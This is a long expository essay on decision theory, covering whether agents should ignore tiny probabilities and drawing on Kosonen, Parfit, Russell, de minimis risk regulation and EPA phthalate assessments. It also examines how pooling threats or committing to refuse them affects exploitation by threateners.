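4. Paying would leave it with a 1.5% chance of 100, less the fee, which it values at 1.4. So it pays.

The agent could have refused to pay and then, if it won, refused the exchange. It would have had the same ticket and been 0.1 units richer whether or not the draw came up.

In a note on the exchange between Isaacs, Smith and Monton, Kosonen says that evaluating similar choices collectively does not help an agent avoid this exploitation. Paying a fee to withdraw an offer has little in common with exchanging a sure prize for a gamble, so it is doubtful that the two choices are relevantly similar. If the agent judges them together anyway, it will find that the best plan is to refuse both times, which it values at 1.5. But if the draw comes up, it will still prefer the gamble to the sure 100,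 so it needs some further reason to carry out the plan.

Ignoring the future would also protect the agent here. It would refuse to pay, because its ticket looks better without the fee, and then accept the exchange if it won. But Kosonen shows that a seller can exploit such an agent by reversing the order. The agent starts with the 0.75% chance of 1,000, which it considers worthless, and pays 0.1 to exchange it for the 1.5% chance of 100. If it wins the draw, it accepts the seller's offer to swap the 100 for a 50% chance of 1,000. Overall, it again has a 0.75% chance of 1,000, but has lost 0.1 units. An agent that looked ahead would have refused the first exchange, so foresight helps in this version, although it hurts in the other. Short-sightedness also leads to Discounter's Ruin.

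Kosonen considers several rules that fall between planning and short-sightedness. One of them, Self-Regulation, forbids a step that will lead the agent to follow a plan it would not have chosen from the full list of plans, provided that another available step avoids this. In the original pump, the only plan the agent would have chosen is to refuse both the fee and the exchange. Paying the fee leads to a different plan, and so does refusing it, because the agent would then accept the exchange. The rule therefore forbids neither step.

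A narrower rule forbids the agent from paying for anything it could keep for free. This stops it from paying the fee, but it then accepts the exchange if it wins. At the start, it therefore has a prospect it values at 0 when it could have had one it values at 1.4. Kosonen finds it hard to justify a rule that forbids the better of these two plans and allows the worse one. The seller can also get around such rules by slightly changing the ticket's chance of winning when the agent pays, so that the agent is no longer paying for exactly what it already had.

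### What commitment costs

The remaining possibility is Resolute Choice, the policy of carrying out an adopted plan unless something unexpected happens. A resolute agent refuses to pay the fee, and if the draw comes up, it keeps the 100 even though it would normally prefer the gamble. Kosonen allows that a discounter might accept this. Choosing a sure 100 over a 50% chance of 1,000 is overcautious by the agent's own standards, but many people would do it.

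She then gives a version with losses. The threshold is again 1%. A draw gives the agent a 98% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 2% chance of facing a gamble. The gamble has a 49% chance of losing 1,000,000 units and a 51% chance of gaining 1. Before the draw, the chance of the loss is 2% × 49% = 0.98%, so the agent ignores it and values its position at 1.

The seller says that if the draw comes up, he will let the agent out of the gamble with no gain or loss. The agent would certainly accept, since 49% is far above its threshold. With this offer in place, it has only a 98% chance of gaining 1 unit, which it values at 0.98. The seller will withdraw the offer for a fee of 0.01. The agent calculates that its position would then be worth 0.99, so it pays to give up its only way out of a 49% chance of disaster.

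A resolute agent refuses to pay the 0.01-unit fee and, if the draw comes up, stays in the gamble as planned. In every case it ends up 0.01 units richer than the agent that paid. But both agents run the same 0.98% risk of losing a million units, an expected loss of 9,800 units. An agent that refused the fee and then left the gamble would avoid this risk and give up only about 0.01 units in expected gains.

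Kosonen concludes that discounting is untenable when combined with Resolute Choice, since no reasonable theory recommends accepting a 49% chance of something terrible for a tiny gain. A defender might answer that resolute agents are supposed to make choices that would be unreasonable outside a plan. Kosonen replies that even a resolute agent could not reasonably make this one. The loss can be as large as we like, and in other versions the gamble is almost certain to cause it by the time of the second choice. For instance, if the draw has a 1% chance of coming up and the gamble then has a 99% chance of disaster, the total risk at the outset is 0.99%, and the agent still ignores it.

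She adds that the problem remains even for an agent that rejects Resolute Choice. If it could lock in its second decision at the start, it would choose to stay in the gamble. She acknowledges that some will call this objection question-begging, because calling it irrational to lock in the gamble may just mean that the agent shouldn't have ignored the 0.98% risk. That reply seems fair for an agent deciding before the draw, but it doesn't defend a resolute agent that stays in after the draw has come up, when the risk is 49% and it can still walk away.

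A lower threshold makes the situation rarer but no less bad. With Monton's threshold, the draw would need about a one in a quadrillion chance of coming up, so the agent would almost certainly never face the second choice. If it did, a resolute agent would still accept a 49% chance of disaster.

Commitment is much easier to defend with repeated threats. An agent that plans to look before every crossing, or to pay all the threateners, only has to take precautions that seem slightly wasteful at the time. Its plan is more cautious than its judgement at each choice, because the plan accounts for risks that the agent would ignore individually. In the money pump with losses, the plan is less cautious than the agent's later judgement, because a risk that was negligible at the start has grown to 49%. The same is true of a plan to refuse every demand in the three-stage threat.

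A defender could therefore recommend sticking to a plan only when it is more cautious than one's judgement at the time. An agent that did this would look before crossing the road, and it would leave the gamble if the draw came up. But at the start it would foresee leaving while still ignoring the 0.98% chance of disaster, so it would pay the seller 0.01 to make leaving impossible.

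## Whose choices and which risks belong in the total?

Even if each agent judges all its own choices together, a large risk can remain when the choices are spread across many people. Suppose a million threateners each approach a different resident of a city and threaten to poison the reservoir that everybody drinks from. The threats are independent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being real. Each resident hears only one demand, so none has a series of choices to judge together. If they all ignore probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, everyone refuses, and the city has a 63% chance of at least one poisoning.

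Kosonen quotes the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 listed ignoring tiny chances among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". Parfit thought people can usually ignore a very small chance. But he thought they should not ignore it when they may affect very many people or when people will take the chance very many times, and both conditions hold in the city.

### Asteroid

In Kosonen's main example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of deflecting it, and using one is a small burden on its operator. If enough operators try, at least one will probably succeed. For example, suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%.

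State Discounting gives each operator a reason not to bother. Under this rule, the agent sorts the ways the world might be into states, ignores any state with a probability below t, and maximises expected utility over the rest. It considers the ignored states only to break ties. For an operator deciding whether to fire, there are three states:

| State | Probability if nobody else fires | Probability if everybody else fires |
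|---|---|---|
| Collision whatever this operator does | 99.995% | about 0.7% |
| Collision only if this operator does nothing | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 3 million |
| No collision whatever this operator does | 0 | about 99.3% |

Firing helps only in the middle state, which an operator with Buffon's threshold ignores whatever the others do. In the remaining states firing is a small waste, so the operator does not fire. All 100,000 operators reason the same way, so the asteroid hits.

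Parfit called this kind of case an Each-We Dilemma. A theory faces one if there could be cases where "if each does better in this theory's terms, we do worse". Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, it doesn't require anyone to be selfish. The operators can all be impartial altruists who accept the same moral theory and still fail to stop the asteroid.

The usual answer to such problems appeals to expected benefits. One vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but if it does, it affects millions of people, so voting may still be worth the trouble. As Kosonen notes, a discounter can't give this answer, because it treats that chance as zero.

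An operator that uses Tail Discounting avoids this problem because it considers the overall chance of a collision, which is far above the threshold, and counts even a small reduction in it. Kosonen therefore uses a different case against rules that ignore improbable outcomes rather than states. In it, many asteroids each have a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, and each operator can aim at only one. She concludes that under these rules, every operator should do nothing. But that follows only if each operator considers its own asteroid in isolation. If it combines all the asteroids into one prospect, the chance of a collision is again far above the threshold, and removing one asteroid counts. Background risk then leads the operator to do its share, just as it led an agent to pay the mugger in Cibinel's dilemma.

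State Discounting also has trouble with choices that involve only one agent. The agent could try to avoid the cycles described earlier by comparing every option with doing nothing, but Kosonen shows that this can make it prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and humanity will last another billion years unless a space programme extends its future. Programme 1 offers a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. Programme 2 has the same results except in one event of probability 1%, where it gives two billion years instead of five.

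The agent ignores the chance of five billion years under both programmes. Programme 2 has a 4% chance of two billion years, compared with 3% for Programme 1, so the agent values Programme 2 at 1.04 billion years and Programme 1 at 1.03 billion. It chooses Programme 2, although Programme 1 is at least as good whatever happens.

### Celebratory Gunfire

An act can also spread small risks over many potential victims. In Kosonen's Celebratory Gunfire case, the shooting above a crowd mentioned earlier, everyone also enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Suppose there are 20,000 people and the falling bullet has an 80% chance of hitting one of them, so each person's risk is 1 in 25,000. Suppose also that the excitement is worth 1 unit to each person and an injury is worth −100,000 units.

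With Buffon's threshold, every bystander ignores their own risk of injury and welcomes the shot. For the crowd as a whole, though, the shot brings 20,000 units of excitement and an expected loss of 80,000, and an 80% chance that someone is injured is too large to ignore. The shot is therefore worse overall, even though it is better for each person.

This contradicts ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person. Kosonen argues that discounters have to reject the principle, because otherwise they would permit arbitrarily severe harms in return for little or no benefit. She counts this as a drawback of discounting. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have to reject the principle here, since each bystander would expect to lose 4 units and gain 1, and would object to the shot.

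If the gunman asked for permission, every bystander would give it, so unanimous consent from discounters is poor evidence that something is safe. If he demanded money for not shooting, the bystanders would pay nothing and would regard his leaving as a small loss, even though stopping him would save the crowd 60,000 units on average.

### Counting other people's choices

Kosonen argues that discounters can avoid Each-We Dilemmas only by accepting what she calls Collective Difference-Making. This requires each agent to take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She distinguishes two readings of this requirement.

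On one reading, everyone chooses a threshold low enough to prevent the dilemmas, and lowers it further if they arise anyway. For all 100,000 operators to count their own effect when the others are firing too, the threshold can't be higher than about 1 in 3 million. With 200,000 systems, the limit falls to about 1 in 440 million because each operator is even less likely to make the difference.

On the other reading, the threshold stays the same, but everyone's choices count toward one total probability. If that total is above the threshold, nobody discounts. Each operator reasons as if it faced all 100,000 choices itself, one after another, and calculates a 99.3% chance of success. This extends Smith and Monton's view of one agent's repeated choices to many agents.

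Lowering the threshold brings the agent closer to paying Pascal's mugger, but adding up everyone's choices doesn't necessarily do so. The googolplex of people in Kosonen's earlier example may all ignore him, because their chances all depend on the same magic and the total probability stays tiny.

She leaves several details open, including whether enough of the other agents must also refrain from discounting. Suppose an operator knows that the other 99,999 will stay idle. If they all fired, they would almost certainly stop the asteroid, but firing alone gives only a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If the total covers what the group could do, the operator should fire, even though it would ignore the same chance if it were the only operator. If the total covers only what people will actually do, the operator stays idle like the rest, and the dilemma remains.

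### Why should one agent answer for the group?

Nothing one operator can do produces the group's chance of success, so a consequentialist who judges acts by what they change will ask why that chance should matter. Kosonen surveys several answers.

One view is that groups, like individuals, have reasons to act, even if their members have never coordinated. On this view, the operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, and each has a reason to do its part. The philosopher Julia Nefsky holds a related view, that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference. A vote can help elect a candidate who wins by thousands if, when the voter cast it, the result was still open and depended on whether enough people would vote that way.

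This fits elections better than asteroids, because a vote for the winner is part of the majority that elects her, while a shot that misses contributes nothing to deflecting an asteroid. Kosonen notes that Nefsky does not seem to count such cases, where each person has a small chance of producing the result alone, as collective harm.

Under rule-consequentialism, people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule of firing at asteroids does far better than a rule of ignoring small chances, so the operators should fire. But a rule of weighing every chance, however small, would also save the Earth. So a discounter who appeals to rule-consequentialism still has to show that the best rules include a threshold.

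Evidential decision theory gives a more precise answer. It recommends the act with the best expected results, given that the agent chooses it. Causal decision theory, its main rival, counts only what the act would cause. Suppose an operator thinks the others reason much as she does and, for simplicity, that they will either all fire or all stay idle. She puts the chance that they all fire at 80% if she fires and 20% if she doesn't. The chance of a collision is then about 21% if she fires and 80% if she doesn't, and no discounter would ignore that difference.

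The answer works only for agents who are sufficiently alike. If an operator's choice tells her little about the others' choices, the difference she considers is again at most 1 in 20,000. The answer may work better for the residents of the threatened city, since they have all received the same kind of demand and may respond similarly.

Kosonen uses the idea to answer people who would ignore their chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or its long-term potential. On her figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 1 in 10 billion, which looks negligible. But a billion dollars from all donors combined might lower it by at least 1 in 100,000. She calls this estimate conservative and thinks a chance of that size plausibly counts. It is above Condorcet's threshold, though a donor who uses Buffon's could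 still ignore it.

She adds that rejecting Collective Difference-Making doesn't help a discounter, because discounting then leads to Each-We Dilemmas, which make it implausible. This is persuasive against State Discounting but less so against Tail Discounting, under which an agent that considers the whole risk of catastrophe already counts a small reduction in it.

### Who else is in the total?

To add up everyone's choices, an agent needs to know who counts. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI do. Evidential decision theory suggests counting others in proportion to their similarity to oneself. An agent could instead count only those who share a collective project. But a new dilemma can arise between those who are counted and anyone left out.

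In her second asteroid case, many planets each have one asteroid approaching and one defence system, which has a tiny chance of working. If every planet uses its system, at least one planet will probably survive. But if the inhabitants of each planet disregard the other planets because they share no project with them, they will all consider their own chance of success negligible and save the cost of trying, so no planet will survive.

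Even if the agent knows who counts, it can hardly know how many small chances they all face. Kosonen adds that the rule can support either ignoring or considering a tiny probability that countless others face choices like the agent's own. If the agent ignores this possibility, it concludes that there are few others, so by its own reckoning it was right to ignore it. If it considers the possibility, it concludes that there are many others, so it was right to consider it.

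### Does it matter what happens in distant galaxies?

Collective Difference-Making also conflicts with separability, the principle that unrelated prospects elsewhere do not affect how prospects here compare. In the case of the planets, whether the people of Earth should fire depends on how many other planets have asteroids coming towards them, although nothing done on Earth will affect those planets. It seems absurd that the people of Earth should have to find out how many other planets are threatened before deciding whether to defend their own.

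Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that full separability asks for too much. It conflicts with stochastic dominance, which says that a prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. His proof starts from a St Petersburg game, W, whose possible prizes are two happy lives, four, eight, and so on, instead of dollars. Let w be the number of lives that W creates, and toss one extra coin to define two more prospects, X and Y:

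| Prospect | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |
| W twice over | 2w | 2w |

X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W has the same probabilities but one more life in each outcome, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason.

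Suppose one prospect is in our galaxy and another is in a distant one. Since W is better than X here and better than Y there, separability implies that W in both places is better than X here with Y there. But the bottom two rows of the table are identical, so the two combinations always create the same number of lives, and neither can be better than the other.

The proof assumes that only the total number of happy lives matters. Russell extends it to any view on which a large enough gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Someone could keep separability by denying this, for example by holding that one galaxy can contain only a limited amount of good. Otherwise, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes let distant events matter, so a discounter can say that it is not alone in doing so.

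This reply has a gap, because the proof needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes, but the asteroid cases have only a few outcomes. Russell notes that separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance. He doubts there is a good reason to accept the restricted principle without the full one, since both are based on the thought that unaffected events are irrelevant.

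In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson instead limits separability to distant events that are probabilistically independent of the local options, as events in ancient Egypt typically are of present choices. Russell's proof doesn't apply to this version, because the same coins decide X, Y and W. As far as Wilkinson can tell, this version is compatible with stochastic dominance. If so, distant asteroids that are independent of ours should still be irrelevant, and the objection to Collective Difference-Making keeps much of its force.

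But a discounter that accepts stochastic dominance has to reject Wilkinson's principle anyway. He shows that the two together imply fanaticism, the view that no chance is too small to matter if the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas had already argued that views which resist fanaticism make choices depend on distant events that those choices don't affect. In Cibinel's dilemma, for example, an unrelated risk of catastrophe can determine whether an agent that uses Tail Discounting pays the mugger. The loss of separability is therefore a serious objection to discounting, but counting other people's choices adds little to it.

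### How wide can the total be?

Kosonen describes a trade-off in how many agents to consider. Considering fewer agents leads to more Each-We Dilemmas, but considering more makes what one should do depend more often on distant choices. With enough agents, one might seldom discount anything.

Suppose the world's 8 billion people may together ignore a total risk of 1 in 10,000. If each person ignores one risk, its probability must be below 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴. Bostrom's Pascal, who thinks the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, can still ignore it and keep his wallet. But if each person has 125 such choices in a lifetime, the threshold falls to 10⁻¹⁶, and Pascal can no longer ignore the promise and has to pay. Including future generations would lower the threshold further.

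When everyone's choices are added up, the combined probability of independent risks soon passes a fixed threshold, so people have to count nearly all the ordinary ones, such as crossings, faulty valves and blackmailers with unrelated motives. The risks they can still ignore are mostly those that share a far-fetched premise, such as the mugger's magic. That may be close to what defenders of discounting wanted. But then the small probability of each risk no longer justifies ignoring it, because a faulty valve may be as unlikely to cause harm as the mugger's magic.

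### Limits for one chemical or for all of them

Regulators face a practical version of this choice. They call a risk de minimis if it is small enough to leave out of a decision, and one commonly proposed limit is a lifetime risk of one in a million. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* recommends that the definition reflect the possibility of multiple sources of risk. The matter had become pressing because, according to the National Academies, analysts could by then detect some substances at parts per trillion, so regulators had to deal with traces that nobody would have noticed ten years earlier.

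If a regulator applies the limit to each substance separately, the total risk can far exceed the limit. A person exposed to 500 substances, each with an independent lifetime risk of just under one in a million, faces a total risk of nearly 1 in 2,000. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, found that de minimis limits are beneficial or harmless in most cases, but that the actual limit can differ greatly from the nominal one. Mumpower therefore recommended judging such a strategy by the whole portfolio of risks.

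But regulators want a limit partly to avoid that much analysis. Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007) argues that policymakers with unlimited powers of reasoning would have no use for such cutoffs, so only the limits of real policymakers' reasoning could justify one. It adds that even then, it isn't clear which cutoffs are justified or how to find out.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this into a dilemma. They argue that no single probability threshold suits every population. In a population of 10²⁰ people, a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² to each person would be expected to kill 100 million, although the philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a risk of that size is negligible. A regulator must therefore take the number of people into account and decide whether to count them locally or all together.

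Suppose a rule lets a town ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death if no more than 1,000 people bear it. Ten thousand towns of 1,000 people each consider a chemical that poses this risk, and each correctly concludes that it may ignore it. Across all the towns, the expected number of deaths is ten, and at least one person will almost certainly die. Lundgren and Stefánsson think that no acceptable rule could treat a sure death as negligible, so the regulator should look at the whole population over time. But then it must consider future exposure and other chemicals that people may introduce later. Nobody can do that calculation, and a rule that required it would save no effort.

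They also object to ignoring a small risk completely, for the same reason the free lottery ticket was a problem for Naive Discounting. If two playground paints differ only in a tiny risk of cancer, a regulator who ignores that risk has no reason to choose the safer one.

The risk analysts Aven and Seif replied that the de minimis principle is still useful in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022) responds to them. The dilemma is strongest against a regulator that wants a guarantee about the total risk. A regulator that wants only a better estimate can add up risks over a scope between a single town and the whole future, and correct the total when new chemicals appear. It will miss some harmful totals, but fewer than if it judged every chemical alone.

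The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done something like this for phthalates, a family of chemicals that includes common plasticizers. In February 2023, the agency released draft principles for judging combined risks and a proposal for applying them to certain phthalates, according to EPA's *Cumulative Risk Assessment Under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. EPA (2025) then analyzed the cumulative risk of five phthalates, estimating people's combined exposure partly from urine samples in a national health survey. The analysis does not set a binding limit. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, reported that the final risk evaluations were published on 6 January 2026 and that rules on managing the risks would follow.

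EPA adds up exposures here, whereas the threatened city had to add up independent chances. EPA mainly asks whether people take in more than a safe amount. If five chemicals act on the body in the same way and a person takes in 30% of the safe amount of each, every chemical would pass on its own, but the combined dose is 150% of a safe one.

The agency still had to decide which exposures it was responsible for. EPA found no products that exposed people to unreasonable risk in the consumer uses it evaluated. But it did not analyse exposure from food, food packaging, cosmetics or medical devices, because other agencies regulate those. The urine samples contain phthalates absorbed from any source, including the ones EPA left out.

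## Does pooling threats give threateners leverage?

Threateners can adapt to how an agent evaluates threats, whereas phthalates don't become more common when a regulator starts adding them up. If threateners learn that an agent combines their threats before comparing them with its threshold, they may send more threats or time them differently. The agent therefore has to consider what its payments will encourage as well as their cost.

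### What a pooling agent pays

Suppose that the threats are independent, that each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being real, and that the agent ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Every threatener threatens the same harm of 1,000,000 units, so the expected harm from each threat is 1 unit. Paying a threatener removes that threat.

As before, 100 threats leave the total just below the threshold, so an agent that pools them and uses Naive Discounting pays nobody. With 101, it counts the harm in full and expects to lose about 101 units if it refuses everybody. Paying any one threatener brings the number back to 100, and the agent then treats its expected loss as zero. It would therefore pay that person up to about 101 units, which is 101 times the expected harm of his threat, and give the other 100 nothing.

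With 1,000 threats, the agent pays 900 people and ignores the other 100. After 899 payments, 101 threats would remain, and the agent would still count them. A 901st payment would remove only harm that it already ignores. It would give up as much as about 1,000 units for the 900 payments together, although they remove only 900 units of expected harm. The extra 100 units are the expected harm of the 100 unpaid threats, which the agent stops counting once the total falls below the threshold.

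Tail Discounting, which cuts a fixed share of probability from each end of a prospect, removes this jump. With 101 threats, the chance of at least one harm is about 0.000101. The agent discards the worst 0.0001, which leaves a chance of about one in a million, so it would pay one threatener about 1 unit and no more. With 1,000 threats, it counts about 0.0009 of the 0.001 chance of harm and would make 900 payments totaling about 900 units. The remaining 100 threats fall within the probability it discards, so it would remove them only if that were free.

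The table gives the most that each kind of agent would pay in total, rounded to the nearest unit or so.

| How the agent decides | 100 threats | 101 threats | 1,000 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled, with Naive Discounting | 0 | 101, to one threatener | 1,000, to 900 threateners |
| Pooled, with Tail Discounting | 0 | 1, to one threatener | 900, to 900 threateners |
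| Expected utility, no threshold | 100, to all 100 | 101, to all 101 | 1,000, to all 1,000 |

Neither kind of pooling agent would pay more to have the whole set of threats withdrawn than an agent that maximises expected utility. But an agent that follows Naive Discounting would pay a peculiar amount to have one threat withdrawn when 100 others remain.

Pruss (2022) also proposed trimming improbable outliers from both ends of a prospect. He considers the biggest objection to neglecting small probabilities to be that they add up over a long enough run, and he thinks trimming can answer it. Trimming does make an agent count the accumulated risk, if the agent trims the whole series of gambles rather than each one separately.

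Because Tail Discounting discards the worst outcomes first, it also limits what a threatener can gain by naming a larger harm. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 threateners raise the harm they threaten to a trillion units. The chance that any of those 50 strikes is about 1 in 20,000, so all the outcomes in which one does fall within the discarded tail. Paying one of them is worth about 1 unit to the agent, the same as paying any other threatener. At equal prices the agent would pay these 50 first, because it breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, but they can't charge more than the others. But once 101 threateners have raised their harms, the agent counts a chance of about one in a million of losing a trillion units, and paying one of them is worth nearly a million units.

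Under either rule, the agent would rather face 100 threats of a trillion units each than 101 threats of a million each, because it ignores the 100 threats. It would give up as many as 101 units to make that exchange under Naive Discounting, or about 1 unit under Tail Discounting. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of extreme caution timidity.

### Paying everybody but nobody in particular

State Discounting, which ignores improbable states in which the agent's act would make a difference, gives no stable answer. Suppose each of the 1,000 threateners wants half a unit. If the agent compares paying everybody with paying nobody, it sees about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the payments will prevent a harm, which is ten times its threshold. It expects paying 500 units to save about 999, so it prefers to pay everybody.

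It then compares paying 1,000 people with paying 999. The last payment matters only if that threat is real, which has a one-in-a-million chance, so the agent prefers to keep the half unit. By the same reasoning, it prefers paying 998 people to paying 999, and so on until it pays nobody, which it considers worse than paying everybody.

A collector acting for all the threateners could profit from this. He sells the agent protection from all 1,000 threats for 500 units. He then offers the agent a hundredth of a unit to give up its protection from one threat. An agent that doesn't look ahead accepts, because it ignores the one-in-a-million chance that this will matter. After repeating the offer for every threat, the collector has returned 10 units and kept 490, and the agent faces all the threats again.

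Kosonen also describes a version of State Discounting that compares all the options at once. If the agent can only pay everybody or nobody, it pays everybody. If it can also pay any number in between, each threat makes a difference between some pair of options. The agent then treats each threat as a separate state with a probability of about one in a million, ignores them all, and pays nobody. The collector should therefore refuse to sell protection from individual threats.

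A vague threshold, which Kosonen allows, could help with the jump under Naive Discounting. Suppose the agent gives the harm no weight when it faces 50 threats or fewer, full weight when it faces 150 or more, and steadily increasing weight in between. Then no single payment in that range is worth more than about 2.5 units to the agent, compared with 101 before. Going from 150 threats to 50 is still worth 150 units to the agent, although it removes only 100 units of expected harm. But the extra 50 units are spread over a hundred threateners, so none of them has much leverage alone.

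This works because the agent has replaced its threshold with a sliding weight. If vagueness means instead that there is no fact about where the threshold lies between those limits, the jump remains. Wherever the threshold is set within those limits, some threatener brings the total above it, and the agent would pay him at least 50 times the expected harm of his threat, though it can't tell which threatener that is. Tail Discounting deals with the jump more cleanly, since averting one more threat of the same size is never worth much more than that threat's expected harm.

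### How threateners would respond

A threatener may gain by recruiting others or choosing his moment if the agent pools threats, because the value of paying him then depends on who else is making threats. He gains nothing from either if the agent evaluates threats separately. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger objects to ignoring small possibilities unless they add up to something significant, because this would violate "a criterion of independent assessment of possibilities", and the stranger advising Pascal agrees.

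A threatener's simplest response to a pooling agent is to add threats. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat implausible, so the threatener has to make it plausible enough. Against a pooling agent, he can instead leave his own threat implausible and recruit a hundred others to make threats too. Their threats must be independent of his and, if the agent uses Naive Discounting, must all name the same harm.

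Even then, the threatener who pushes the total over the threshold may struggle to collect his 101 units, because pooling can make threateners compete with each other. If all 101 are still willing to take money, the agent needs to pay only one, so it can ask for offers and take the lowest. The same happens with 1,000 threateners, since the agent will leave 100 unpaid and each wants to be among the 900 it pays. An agent that maximises expected utility has no such bargaining power, because each payment is worth 1 unit to it whatever the other threateners charge.

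Threateners can avoid this by coordinating. If 101 of them appoint a collector who accepts payment only for the whole group, an agent that uses Naive Discounting will pay him up to about 101 units, or 1 unit per member. An agent that uses Tail Discounting will pay the same group at most about 1 unit in total, but it would pay a group of 1,000 up to about 900.

Threateners profit more by arriving late. Suppose the agent has refused the first hundred threateners and their deadlines for payment have passed, but nobody will know for some time whether the threats were serious. The 101st threatener now has no competitors, because his is the only threat the agent can still remove. If the agent uses Naive Discounting, he can charge nearly 101 units. Once it has paid, 100 threats remain, so the next arrival can charge the same. Nine hundred late arrivals could collect about 90,900 units for removing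 900 units of expected harm, and one person could make all 900 threats if each was new and independent.

An agent that knew the late arrivals were coming would refuse such large demands, since it would lose only about 1,000 units in expectation by refusing everybody. It would need to refuse only the first late arrival, because with 101 threats outstanding, the total would already be above the threshold and each further threat would be worth only about 1 unit. So the agent is in danger mainly when it doesn't know how many more threats to expect. Tail Discounting protects it even then, because no late arrival can get more than about 1 unit from it.

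All these figures rest on the assumption that a payment ends the threat. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied a threatener who can't commit to carrying out his threat if the victim refuses, or to leaving the victim alone after payment. If carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he can't extract any money. If he would benefit from it, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat after the victim has paid. Repetition matters particularly to a pooling agent because it makes payments to get the total probability below its threshold. If the people it pays can threaten it again, the total stays where it was.

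The agent could also assign a lower probability to each threat when there are more of them. When Hiller and Hasan's mugger multiplies his friends, Pascal eventually makes his estimate of the mugger's credibility fall exponentially as the promise grows, to match the growing number of friends. The offer is then worth almost nothing. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that he has no clear reason for the new formula except that he wants the sum to stay finite.

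An agent with a reputation for pooling has a better reason than Pascal did to doubt the threats it receives. People can profit by sending it many threats at once, so a large group of them is probably manufactured. If the agent gives each threat in a suspicious group a probability of one in a billion, it takes about 100,000 threats to reach Buffon's threshold. Discounting threats this way doesn't help against threateners who can prove that their threats are independent and have the stated probability, for instance by using dice. It could also lead the agent to dismiss a large number of real threats as a conspiracy.

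### Refusing threats because they are threats

An agent could refuse to give in to any threat, however credible, instead of weighing probabilities. The case for this policy is strategic, and much of the debate about it comes from AI researchers' work on decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure matters, including in the mind of someone predicting the agent's choice. A blackmailer who correctly predicts that the agent won't pay has no reason to threaten it. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical referee's report on their work, distinguishes being expected to pay, which attracts blackmail, from paying once the blackmail has happened, which may still be the better choice.

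A forum post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that the two sides are discussing different things. In its example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. The post treats refusal as a commitment worth making in advance and proposes calling the study of such cases "commitment theory". On this reading, an agent could adopt a policy of refusing whatever it thought about small probabilities.

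A policy of refusing threats is meant to reduce their number, which a probability threshold does only incidentally. Suppose 1,000 threateners would each demand half a unit from a pooling agent. The agent pays 900 of them a total of 450 units and faces an expected harm of 100 units from the rest, so its expected loss is 550 units. If refusal deters 95% of the threateners, only 50 threats remain, with an expected harm of 50 units. If it deters only 40%, 600 threats remain, and the agent loses more in expectation than it would have by paying. Refusal loses less than paying if it deters more than 45% of the threateners.

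But this assumes that the threateners the policy deters are as likely to be serious as those who remain. With threats this improbable, nearly all the threateners are bluffing, and bluffers presumably give up when they can't get any money. If 950 bluffers leave and every serious threatener stays, the agent receives far fewer threats but faces almost the same risk. Each of the remaining 50 threats then has a probability of about 1 in 50,000.

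Whether a policy deters anybody also depends on whether threateners know about it and believe it. The article *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a potential victim may announce publicly that she will never give in. She would then lose credibility by giving in, which makes her refusal easier to believe. The timing of commitments matters too. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyses a game in which one agent threatens a second to influence its behaviour. A third agent can nullify the threat if it is the first to commit to a response. If it has to commit last, the threatener's best strategy doesn't depend on the third agent's commitment.

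Some threateners may not respond to the agent's policy even if they know it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, which is mainly about conflict between advanced AI systems, points out that an agent adopts a fixed policy so that others can't exploit it. The other side may reason in the same way and make its demands unconditional. The agent might hope that a single opponent won't do this, but it can't expect that none will when there are very many. If one in a thousand threateners ignores its policy, the agent still faces a thousand threats from a million potential threateners. If each of those threats has a one-in-a-million chance of being real, their total risk is ten times Buffon's threshold.

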